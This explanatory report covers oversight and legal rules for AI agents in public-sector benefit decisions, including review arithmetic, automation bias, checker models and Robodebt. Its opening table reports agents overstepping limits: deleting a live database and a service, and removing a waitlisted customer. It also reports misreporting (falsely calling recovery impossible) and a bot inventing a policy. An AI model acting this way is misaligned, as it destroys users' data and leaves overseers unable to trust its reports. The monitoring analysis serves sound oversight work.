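| Incident | Error in the model's output | Faulty permission or missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes a customer's live database (July 2025) | Ran a destructive command, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible | The agent could change live data, and only the prompt told it not to |
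| Amazon's Kiro deletes a software service, causing a 13-hour outage (December 2025) | Chose to delete and rebuild the service | Its operator's access was too broad, and nobody else had to approve |
| An AI assistant changes a gym's bookings (2026) | Went beyond the user's request and removed another customer from a waiting list | The booking system apparently accepted changes that the gym's rules did not allow |
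| The support bot of Cursor, a programming tool, invents a company policy (April 2025) | Told customers they could use a subscription on only one device | The reply went out without a check against the company's real policies |

In the Replit case, the software investor Jason Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. He later recovered the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. Replit responded by separating the databases that developers use for testing from those that customers rely on. This separation would have prevented the loss even if the model had produced the same command.

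Amazon similarly blamed its outage on a person's mistake in setting access controls, not on the AI. It then required a second person's review for access to live systems. It seems fair to blame both the model's choice to delete the service and the access that let it do so. A person with the same access could have deleted the service too, but an experienced engineer would probably have looked for a less drastic repair, and companies buy agents partly so that nobody has to check each step.

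Cursor's support bot caused harm by sending a wrong message. Tighter permissions would not have prevented this, because a support bot has to send messages. New York's MyCity chatbot made the same kind of error when it gave employers wrong advice about tips. An organisation can reduce such errors by having the bot quote approved text on important rules and pass other questions to staff.

### What to measure after launch

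The published trials used invented markets, small models or a few months of supervised work, and even a careful test before launch uses past cases. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring how well its agent decides after launch. For the benefits office, the most important measure is the error rate in a random sample of decisions. To find it, an official should work out each allowance in the sample without seeing the agent's figure.

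The office should break this rate down by group. The overall error rate could be 1% even if the rate is 15% among claimants paid every four weeks, who make up one in twenty, and about 0.3% among everyone else. Small groups need a larger sample, as in the test before launch. The office should also count underpayments and overpayments separately, because they harm claimants in different ways.

Appeals give the office evidence without extra data collection, but the numbers are easy to misread. Suppose claimants object to 200 of 10,000 decisions and the office reverses 60. That is 30% of the objections and 0.6% of the decisions. Neither figure is the error rate, because few people object to receiving too much, and those who struggle with the language of the letter may not object at all. The office learns more by comparing the reversal rate for decisions the agent prepared with the rate for similar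 decisions staff prepared. The reasons for the reversals are also a good source of new test cases.

A near miss is an error stopped before it causes harm, such as a wrong amount that an official corrects or an attempt to open another claimant's file that the software blocks. Near misses are more common than actual harm, so they can reveal a problem sooner. But corrections may fall either because the agent has improved or because officials have stopped looking carefully, so the office still needs the random sample.

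When the model changes, the office needs a separate comparison of the old and new versions. It can run 1,000 recent cases through both and have officials read only those with different results. If the versions disagree on 40 cases, reading them takes a day or two. This comparison will not find errors that both versions make. A small monthly sample will not reliably detect a change after the switch either. In 300 decisions, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% means about six errors instead of three, which could easily be chance. In 3,000 decisions, it means about 60 instead of 30, which is very unlikely to be chance.

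Companies need different measures for agents that order stock or set prices. They should report shortages and leftover stock separately, because a single profit figure can hide an agent that always orders too much. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analyze product recommendation models mathematically and find that if a platform keeps retraining a model on sales influenced by its own recommendations, the range of products it recommends can gradually narrow, with less popular products disappearing first. The paper advises managers to track this concentration over time. An ordering agent could create a similar loop, because a shop gets no sales data on products it has stopped stocking, even if customers still want them.

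These measures are useful only if somebody acts on them. The benefits office should decide before launch which results would make it withdraw one of the agent's permissions, for example two payments to the wrong person in a month. It also needs enough trained staff to take over the cases, or it will be tempted to keep the agent running even when the results are bad.

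## Can people effectively oversee an agent's decisions?

Organisations often keep a human in the loop to guard against errors. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that human review was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The department had lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, according to a calculation in *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026). Rojas said it also lacked contractors to do the reviews.

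Rojas wanted agents to do the work and then report back, but only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a good risk-management framework, a buffer zone between its network and the outside world, and continuous monitoring. These sensible security measures limit how far a faulty or hijacked agent can spread damage. But they would not reveal that an agent had misread a payslip, because an agent with minimal privileges can still make a mistake in the one decision it is allowed to make.

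Officials from other agencies gave different answers. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping people in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, where the giver remains responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building a system to apply its policies to AI tools, and the State Department teaches new diplomats which uses are acceptable. Apart from Phogat's, these answers concern the choice of tools and staff training, not who would check an individual decision.

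### What it takes to review 10,000 decisions

To illustrate Rojas's complaint about resources, suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and an official needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 500 hours (10,000 × 3 ÷ 60), or about 67 people working 7.5 hours each and checking 150 cases a day. If the office cut the check to 30 seconds, about 11 people could do it, but they would hardly have time to open the payslip in each case.

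A random sample of 5% contains 500 decisions and takes 25 hours to check, a day's work for a little over three people. If the agent makes errors in 1% of cases, it makes 100 errors a day, and the sample contains about five of them. The other 95 take effect unnoticed. One day's sample also gives only a rough measure of the error rate, since it could easily contain two errors or nine by chance. After 20 working days, the office will have checked 10,000 decisions and found about 100 errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%.

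The sample can prevent more errors than it directly finds. If 40 of those 100 errors involve four-weekly pay, the office can fix the cause and search its records for other claimants with the same problem. The Agriculture Department already has such data for food benefits. Its reviews of state agencies' cases identify common mistakes, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions.

Even 25 staff hours of oversight a day would be unfamiliar work for many public bodies. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six officials at German agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025). The officials described oversight as a series of approvals, in which a data-protection or security unit examined a project when it started or changed, but seldom afterwards. Staff outside the digital units already had heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect software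 as another burden. Six interviews can't represent German government as a whole, but approvals of this kind are poorly suited to an agent whose errors appear only in daily use.

### When a case is worth a person's time

An office can refer only the riskier cases to a person, rather than checking every case or a sample. Suppose a careful review costs €6, which is ten minutes of an official's time at €36 an hour, and an uncorrected error costs €400. If reviewers catch every error, reviewing a case with error risk *p* saves €400 × *p* on average. That exceeds €6 when *p* is above 1.5% (6 ÷ 400). If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the review saves half as much, and the threshold doubles to 3%. In general, an office should refer a case when *p* > *C* ÷ (*k* × *E*), where *C* is the cost of a review, *E* is the cost of an uncorrected error and *k* is the share of errors that reviewers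 catch.

With an average risk of 1%, reviewing every case this carefully would cost €60,000 a day and prevent losses of at most €40,000. If reviewers notice only 14% of errors, as in one experiment described below, the risk above which review saves more than it costs rises to about 11%.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never make a correct decision wrong. If they catch half of the 100 errors but wrongly change 0.5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they remove 50 errors and add about 50. That rate is plausible, because people who judge the same output often disagree. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 results from an AI application and agreed on 83% of them, which was only moderately better than chance.

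Reviewers also become less attentive as referrals increase. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 referrals and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer received all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software referred only 64% of the actions, 42% got through, even though nobody reviewed the rest. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so an office can't use the simulation to find its own limit.

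Referral depends above all on a good estimate of each case's risk. If the agent reports a 1% risk for a group of cases in which it is wrong 5% of the time, the office will not refer them, although each €6 review would save up to €20. An estimate that is correct on average can also miss the cases that need review. In the earlier example, the error rate was 15% among claimants paid every four weeks and about 0.3% among everyone else. If the agent reported a 1% risk for every claimant, it would be almost exactly right on average, but the office would refer nobody. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence can be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

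An office can avoid part of this problem by referring cases based on facts, such as self-employment or a missing page, and by including some low-risk cases in its random sample. But such referral rules are hard to write for professional judgement. In the Canadian child-welfare study by Moon and colleagues, the model missed the developments that only trained social workers recognise. A rule that relied on the same model to find exceptions would fail to refer those cases to the people best able to judge them.

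The €400 figure raises a different problem when the decision affects someone's rights. An underpayment costs the benefits office nothing unless the claimant objects, and may save it money, while the claimant may be unable to pay the rent. An office that counts only its own losses will therefore refer too few cases to a person. If it also counts the claimant's loss, at €10,000 for a wrongly stopped allowance, the threshold falls to 0.06% and nearly every such case is referred. This calculation still treats a claimant's right to reasons or a hearing as a cost to weigh, but the right exists even if the decision is very probably correct. The next section covers the resulting legal duties.

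### How often reviewers notice errors

This arithmetic depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which can be low because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the experiment closest to the benefits office, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Some worked alone, and the others saw suggestions that supposedly came from a chatbot. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so that they could set the accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

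Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, while those with a nearly perfect chatbot (at least 96% accurate) answered 76% correctly. But wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, especially on questions that the caseworkers could have answered themselves. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% without advice to about 30% with a wrong suggestion, although this result is based on only four questions. Caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, as the correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

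Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. They scored 76% with the nearly perfect chatbot, but would have scored at least 96% if they had copied its answers. Reviewers in a benefits office can likewise make both kinds of mistake, approving an agent's errors and overruling its correct proposals. They would probably do better than these caseworkers, who help clients with a dozen or more programmes and do not decide claims.

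Doctors have similar difficulties. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. The physicians scored 14 percentage points lower when three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors than when none did. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment on radiologists that found a larger effect. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a simulated AI suggested the wrong category. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

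The lowest catch rate comes from a study of approval prompts, the setup closest to the "act after approval" grade. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An official who checks one case every three minutes would reach 50 cases in two and a half hours.

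These results may exaggerate the problem for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine earlier studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their usual work. Where experts did realistic work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, so an official who knows the housing rules would probably notice more than 13.6% of errors.

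*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in a working hospital, also offers some reassurance. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not, so the doctors evidently did not copy the assessments wholesale. But the comparison does not test how doctors respond to a wrong assessment, which is what matters for oversight. The Los Angeles and Pakistani studies are better guides because they did test this, with professionals and fairly realistic questions.

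Long use of agents may further weaken reviewers' ability to oversee them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. She argued that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. An official who no longer calculates allowances, for example, may eventually stop recognising an implausible one. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on research into other tasks. They acknowledge the objection that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but reply that overseeing an agent requires following a whole sequence of actions rather than judging one page at a time.

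They recommend several remedies, including breaks, regular work without AI, and having reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. In the benefits office, the official would enter the pay period and monthly income from the payslip before the software revealed the agent's figures. This takes longer but makes it much harder to overlook a four-week pay period. Asking people fewer and better questions also helps. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a single command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt the agent more often. A high approval rate therefore does not always mean that nobody is watching.

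### Five ways to check an agent

The table compares approval of each case with four other forms of oversight, for 10,000 decisions that contain 100 errors. Under the table's assumptions, reviewers notice half of the errors they see, and the office refers a tenth of its cases, which include 60 of the errors.

| Method | Staff time | Effect on the 100 errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | 500 hours at three minutes each | Stops about 50 before they take effect | Attention falls, and reviewers may spoil correct decisions |
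| Random audit of 5% | 25 hours | Includes about 5, after they take effect | Measures errors more than it prevents them |
| Referral of exceptions | 167 hours at ten minutes each | Stops about 30 before they take effect | Misses errors in cases that look safe |
| Second model as checker | A few hours to examine its alarms | Depends on whether both models make the same mistakes | Shared errors, and sensitivity to misleading text |
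| Appeal | Depends on the number of objections | Corrects errors that claimants notice and contest | Slow, and many people never appeal |

A second model can check an agent's actions cheaply and without getting tired. Anthropic's auto mode checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, which might bias its decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

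An earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the model had identified the danger but misclassified something the user said as permission. The checker also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary actions would produce about 40 false alarms, or two hours of review. Anthropic, which sells the product and ran the comparison itself, still advises people to review high-stakes changes personally.

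An error in a benefit claim is also harder for such a checker to catch than a dangerous command. A command that deletes a database is alarming by itself, but an incorrect allowance of €260 looks as normal as the correct €208. The checker would have to recalculate the amount from the payslip. It should do so without seeing the first answer, because *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about the result can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Telling the judge to ignore such claims is not a complete solution, since this can also remove helpful corrections.

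Having a model screen an agent's actions helps only if the person overseeing the agent acts on the model's warnings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model screened the actions and correctly referred all seven to the participants, who blocked only 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", and blocked about 40%. Participants in that group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

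Yan's prompts described each action neutrally and did not indicate that the model had found a problem. A more specific warning seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on three models from other companies or model families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The benefits office could similarly tell its official that a second model had calculated €208, and highlight the pay period on the payslip.

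Appeals add information that the other methods lack, because claimants know how often they are paid. But when people make the decisions, errors can be common and appeals slow. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites research that found that 44% of refusals of US food benefits were incorrect. In 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died before receiving one. An appeal protects people only if the decision letter states the income and pay period that the office used, and if an official can correct a mistake within days.

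### Should a person have to approve every decision?

Supporters of mandatory approval can accept most of these figures. Of the five methods, only approval has a person review every decision before it takes effect, which matters most when the harm is hard to reverse. A person can also consider an argument that nobody foresaw, like the driver's missing road sign. Slow human review also limits the damage from a sudden fault, since an agent that misreads a new form cannot send out 10,000 wrong decisions in a morning. On this view, low catch rates are a reason to give reviewers more time and better screens. Rojas's staff shortage resulted from the government's own cuts, and claimants should not lose a safeguard because of them.

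Opponents reply that requiring a signature on every case may protect the office's reputation better than it protects claimants. They argue that a safeguard that misses most errors can be worse than none, because everyone else relies on it. Managers may give an agent more authority, and test it less, because an official signs each decision. The 500 hours could also protect claimants much more if used differently. An office could spend 25 hours on a random audit and 167 on careful review of exceptions, and still have about 300 for talking to claimants and deciding appeals quickly. Delay also harms people, and the existing human system makes many mistakes.

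The disagreement depends largely on how many errors an office's reviewers catch in their normal work and how many correct decisions they wrongly change, both of which the office can measure. It can measure the first by planting errors. The software occasionally inserts a proposal with a known mistake, records whether the official notices, and withdraws the proposal before it takes effect. If officials catch 90 of 100 planted errors and rarely change a correct decision, approval is probably worth keeping for serious decisions. If they catch 14, their approval offers little protection. Without such a measurement, the office may not notice that its reviewers are missing errors, because what Reid and colleagues call "oversight saturation" can begin long before any visible failure.

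A fair trial would also give both systems the same number of staff hours. The office could randomly assign some cases to universal approval and others to a combination of referral, audit and fast appeals. Officials who did not know which system had handled a case would then work out the correct result. None of the experiments above made this comparison, so they show how well people review decisions but not whether the same people could have achieved more by using their time differently.

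Until such results exist, offices can best decide which cases need human approval by considering how severe the harm would be and how likely it is that they could reverse it. The benefits office could require approval before it stops or sharply reduces a payment, and give the official the original documents and enough time to review them. It could rely on a second calculation and a random audit for a change of a few euros, which it can correct the following month. Offices where officials catch a high share of errors could reasonably require approval in more cases.

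### Who is blamed when a reviewer misses an error

An approval leaves a record of who gave it and when, so the reviewer is the easiest person to blame when a decision turns out wrong, even though they often had little chance to catch the mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of these, the approval prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the 105, the user had allowed actions automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts. Those users knowingly took a risk, but the software's design gave them a strong reason to take it.

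The same thing can happen in the benefits office if the approval screen leaves out the payslip. An official who sees the payslip but has 150 cases to finish that day could notice the four-week pay period, but will often miss it. Managers chose the screen and the workload, so they should bear most of the responsibility in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies and policymakers currently place almost the whole burden on users by telling them to double-check results but giving them few ways to do so.

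Planted errors offer a fairer test of an individual's conduct. If only 14 of 100 colleagues notice an error under the same conditions, missing it is normal, whereas carelessness is a more plausible explanation if 95 notice it. The office's log should therefore record what the reviewer saw, how long the case was open and how many cases the reviewer had already handled that day. A reviewer's own sense of control is much weaker evidence. Yan's participants reported similarly high control under all three arrangements, even though one arrangement blocked far fewer unwanted actions.

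Reviewers need some responsibility for the errors they miss, or they have little reason to look for them. An official who had ten minutes to check a case and approved it without opening the available payslip has done the job badly. But records of missed errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and managers may be tempted to use them in performance reviews. Staff who fear punishment can protect themselves by rejecting every doubtful proposal, which delays correct payments. The office will learn more if it first responds to a missed error by giving the reviewer a break, a smaller caseload or a clearer screen.

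## What rules must public bodies follow when they use agents?

Legislators and central ministries have set rules for how public bodies may use AI, so these bodies can't simply choose their own safeguards. Most of the rules are written for AI systems that produce one result for one decision, such as a score or a yes or no. An agent makes many smaller choices before it reaches a result, and it is often unclear which of them the rules cover.

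To compare the rules, suppose the benefits office adds a sentence to its agent's prompt about converting four-weekly pay to a monthly figure. The agent then applies the conversion to a man who is already paid monthly, and calculates his monthly pay as €1,679 instead of €1,550. It cuts his housing allowance from €360 to €208, when the correct amount is €260. An official approves the change, so the man receives €52 a month less than he should.

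### Law, binding instructions and guidance

The European Union's AI Act binds both public bodies and companies. The United States has no equivalent federal statute, but federal agencies must follow instructions issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The main memo is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It largely continues the previous administration's approach, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

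An instruction to agencies protects a claimant less than a law does. OMB states that its memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue an agency just for ignoring it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is also an instruction to federal departments. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance, but it specifically addresses AI agents.

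| Instrument | Status | Who it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Public bodies and companies | Most duties for benefit systems start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Law | Anyone processing personal data | In force since 2018 |
| M-25-21 | Binding instruction | US federal agencies, except national security systems | Main safeguards due by 3 April 2026 |
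| M-25-22 | Binding instruction | US federal purchases of AI | In force since 2025 |
| Canada's directive | Binding instruction | Federal departments | In force since 2019, with later amendments |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Any organisation using agents | Published in 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses in areas such as benefits and employment from August 2026 to December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. A public body that introduces a high-risk system before the new date has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design after the duties start. This gives public bodies a reason to introduce agents early. Vendors may withdraw a language model after only a year or so, and it is unclear whether replacing the model counts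 as a significant change.

Some duties already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments did not postpone the Act's general transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A national law can permit such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. An official's approval may take a decision outside this restriction, but only if the official really assesses the case.

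### Identifying high-impact uses

The strictest duties apply only to certain uses, so an agency first has to classify its agent. In the EU, an agent used for the housing allowance is fairly clearly high-risk, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits.

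In the United States, a public body's use of AI is high-impact if the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that a use is high-impact when the output helps determine whether someone continues to qualify for a benefit. An official can overrule this presumption in writing, but human review alone is not enough to justify doing so, since a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The agency would have to show that the deciding official had some other main basis for the decision, which is hard to argue when that official only approved the agent's figure.

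Agencies can still read the high-impact test narrowly. In August 2026 the US government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The two documents can be reconciled if the software's output only supplements a recruiter's own assessment, but that is much harder to argue if recruiters mostly read the applications the software ranks highest.

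The EU's AI Act has similar exceptions. According to examples from the European Commission, a system is not high-risk if it only indicates which official should assess a benefit application, or if it matches people with suitable services and fills in their applications. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people. An agent that evaluates a person's finances may well be profiling them, so an office can't rely on this exemption just by calling its agent "preparatory".

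Canada uses four impact levels instead of one threshold. The level depends on how serious a decision's effects are, how long they last and whether they can be reversed. Higher levels carry stricter duties. Reducing the allowance by €52 a month, which the office can later repay, might therefore need fewer safeguards than ending it. Several levels seem to suit agents better than one threshold, because an agent can hold different permissions for different actions.

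### Assessment before use

An agency must test a high-impact system and write an impact assessment before using it. Agencies without access to the model itself can test it by sending it queries and examining the results. OMB requires the assessment to cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its cost, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

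The European assessment focuses on the people affected. *Article 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a public body to describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the harm occurs. The body can reuse relevant parts of its data-protection assessment, and must send the results to a supervisory authority. The EU's AI Office is to provide a template questionnaire.

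A good assessment would identify people with unusual pay periods as a group at risk, and the tests would include them. But the man's problem began later, when someone added a sentence to the prompt. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European duty applies to a system's first use, after which the public body must update any information it considers out of date. The American memo also calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", a change that alters the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. The new sentence arguably meets this definition, but the office could find that out only by testing the new prompt on claimants with monthly pay. An office should therefore rerun some test cases even after a minor change to the prompt.

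The temporary exemption for pilots is another weakness. OMB excuses small, short trials from the minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let participants opt out where possible. The exemption is reasonable when an agent only writes drafts, but much less so when the pilot changes real payments.

### Notice and reasons

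Under the AI Act, public bodies will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Deployer obligations*, a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR. This right will have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until then.

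A letter stating only that "an AI system assisted with this decision" would not help the man much. He could spot the mistake at once if the letter stated, "We counted your pay of €1,550 as four-weekly pay, which equals €1,679 a month." The facts behind a decision are usually more useful to a claimant than a description of the technology, and the office can easily copy them from the calculator's inputs.

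Canada's directive requires notice before an automated decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards. M-25-21 sets seven minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, none of which requires an agency to tell people that it used AI. However, the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the state must give welfare recipients notice and a chance to be heard before it ends their payments. This constitutional right applies whatever technology the agency uses.

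An explanation also depends on which records survive. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official text of that article of the AI Act, requires public bodies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short if the office claims a debt two years later. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that AI output can become a federal record when an agency relies on it in a decision. But agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next record. If an agency treated the converted figure of €1,679 as intermediary, it could lawfully destroy the record of the mistake while the reduced award remained.

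### Human review and appeal

OMB requires agencies to offer people affected by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can use an existing appeals process. The AI Act relies on national law for appeals, but it sets requirements for the people who oversee a system while it operates. According to the European Commission text, they need competence, training, authority and support. An official who has to approve 150 cases in a day could fairly argue that the office has not provided that support.

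The American memo requires oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve every decision. The Agriculture Department official who, Will reported, called a human in the loop "untenable" could therefore try to meet this requirement through audits, referrals and appeals instead. Canada is stricter and requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. The experimental evidence on whether such a person would catch the agent's mistakes is discouraging.

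Whoever decides the man's appeal also needs to see his payslip. The calculation from "monthly income: €1,679" is correct, so checking it would not reveal an error in the income figure itself. None of the rules above explicitly requires the payslip to be provided, so the office has to write this into its own procedures.

### Public registers

Most US agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. They must also publish summaries of any decision to waive a safeguard or to classify a presumed high-impact use as not high-impact. The Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses, and M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, which include military command systems such as Maven. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. The largest government deployments described earlier are therefore among the least visible in public registers.

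Public bodies in the EU may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Canada publishes the results of its impact assessments. Someone could not learn from a register entry that their own allowance was wrong. But the entry could help a welfare adviser who has seen the same odd figure in three clients' letters, because the adviser would know that one system had produced all three. Registers would be more useful if agencies also published error rates and the dates of major changes, which these rules do not generally require.

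### Monitoring and the power to stop

Agencies must keep monitoring a high-impact system after launch. OMB wants this monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system or its data. In the man's case, a monthly audit might show that the office had converted the pay of dozens of people who were already paid monthly.

Under the AI Act, a public body that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The American memo requires agencies to stop using AI that does not meet the minimum safeguards, but a chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that has already cut the staff who used to do the work could easily argue this.

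M-25-21 applies to the part of a system that relies on AI, so an office that has to stop using an agent could withdraw only the step that interprets payslips and have staff enter the figures. It would also have to find and repay the people it had already underpaid, which is possible only if the log shows whose pay the agent converted.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows which of these duties matter most when a system is wrong from the start. From 2015, the government compared tax office records of benefit claimants' yearly income with the income they had reported every two weeks. If a claimant did not explain a difference with payslips, the system spread their yearly income evenly across the year and claimed back any apparent overpayment.

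Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no income while receiving benefits. Their yearly income of A$26,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing. The scheme could then demand repayment of benefits they had been entitled to.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was not valid, and it later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of debts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

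Although people received letters and some won their appeals, these protections were not enough. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed those rulings nor changed the scheme. A duty to stop the system when appeals reveal a general fault would have helped far more people than correcting one debt at a time.

A proper assessment before launch could have prevented the harm. OMB's requirement to show that data are fit for their purpose would have exposed the problem, because a yearly total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But government lawyers had already raised doubts in 2014, and the scheme went ahead. An assessment that stays inside the department can be ignored in the same way. The European duty to send the results to an outside authority offers better protection, provided that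 the authority reads them.

Robodebt would also have fallen outside some of today's AI rules. It used simple arithmetic, and M-25-21 does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The AI Act has a similar limit. Canada's directive would have applied, because it covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. The Canadian approach makes more sense for duties such as notice and appeal, because a claimant has little reason to care whether a wrong debt came from a language model or from arithmetic.

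### One decision, many small choices

Before the man's allowance changed, the agent had chosen which documents to open, how to interpret his payslip, which rule to apply and whether to ask him anything. The legal duties mostly apply to the final amount. That works if the important choices are visible in the amount or the reasons for it, but often they aren't. Rystrøm and colleagues call such choices "discretionary micro-decisions", a useful term because each one can look too minor to assess.

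Some choices never lead to a formal decision. If an agent closes an enquiry, or does not ask for a document that would have increased someone's allowance, nobody sends a letter and there is nothing to appeal. OMB's general discussion of risk mentions AI that "silently declines to take an action", but its definition of high-impact AI still requires an output that forms a principal basis for a decision or action.

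Agents are also harder to classify, because the Commission's examples describe systems with one stable purpose, such as routing an application to an official. An agent might route an application, detect a missing payslip and estimate the applicant's income in a single run. Routing is outside the high-risk category, but estimating income is probably inside it. The safest approach is to classify the agent by the most serious action its permissions allow.

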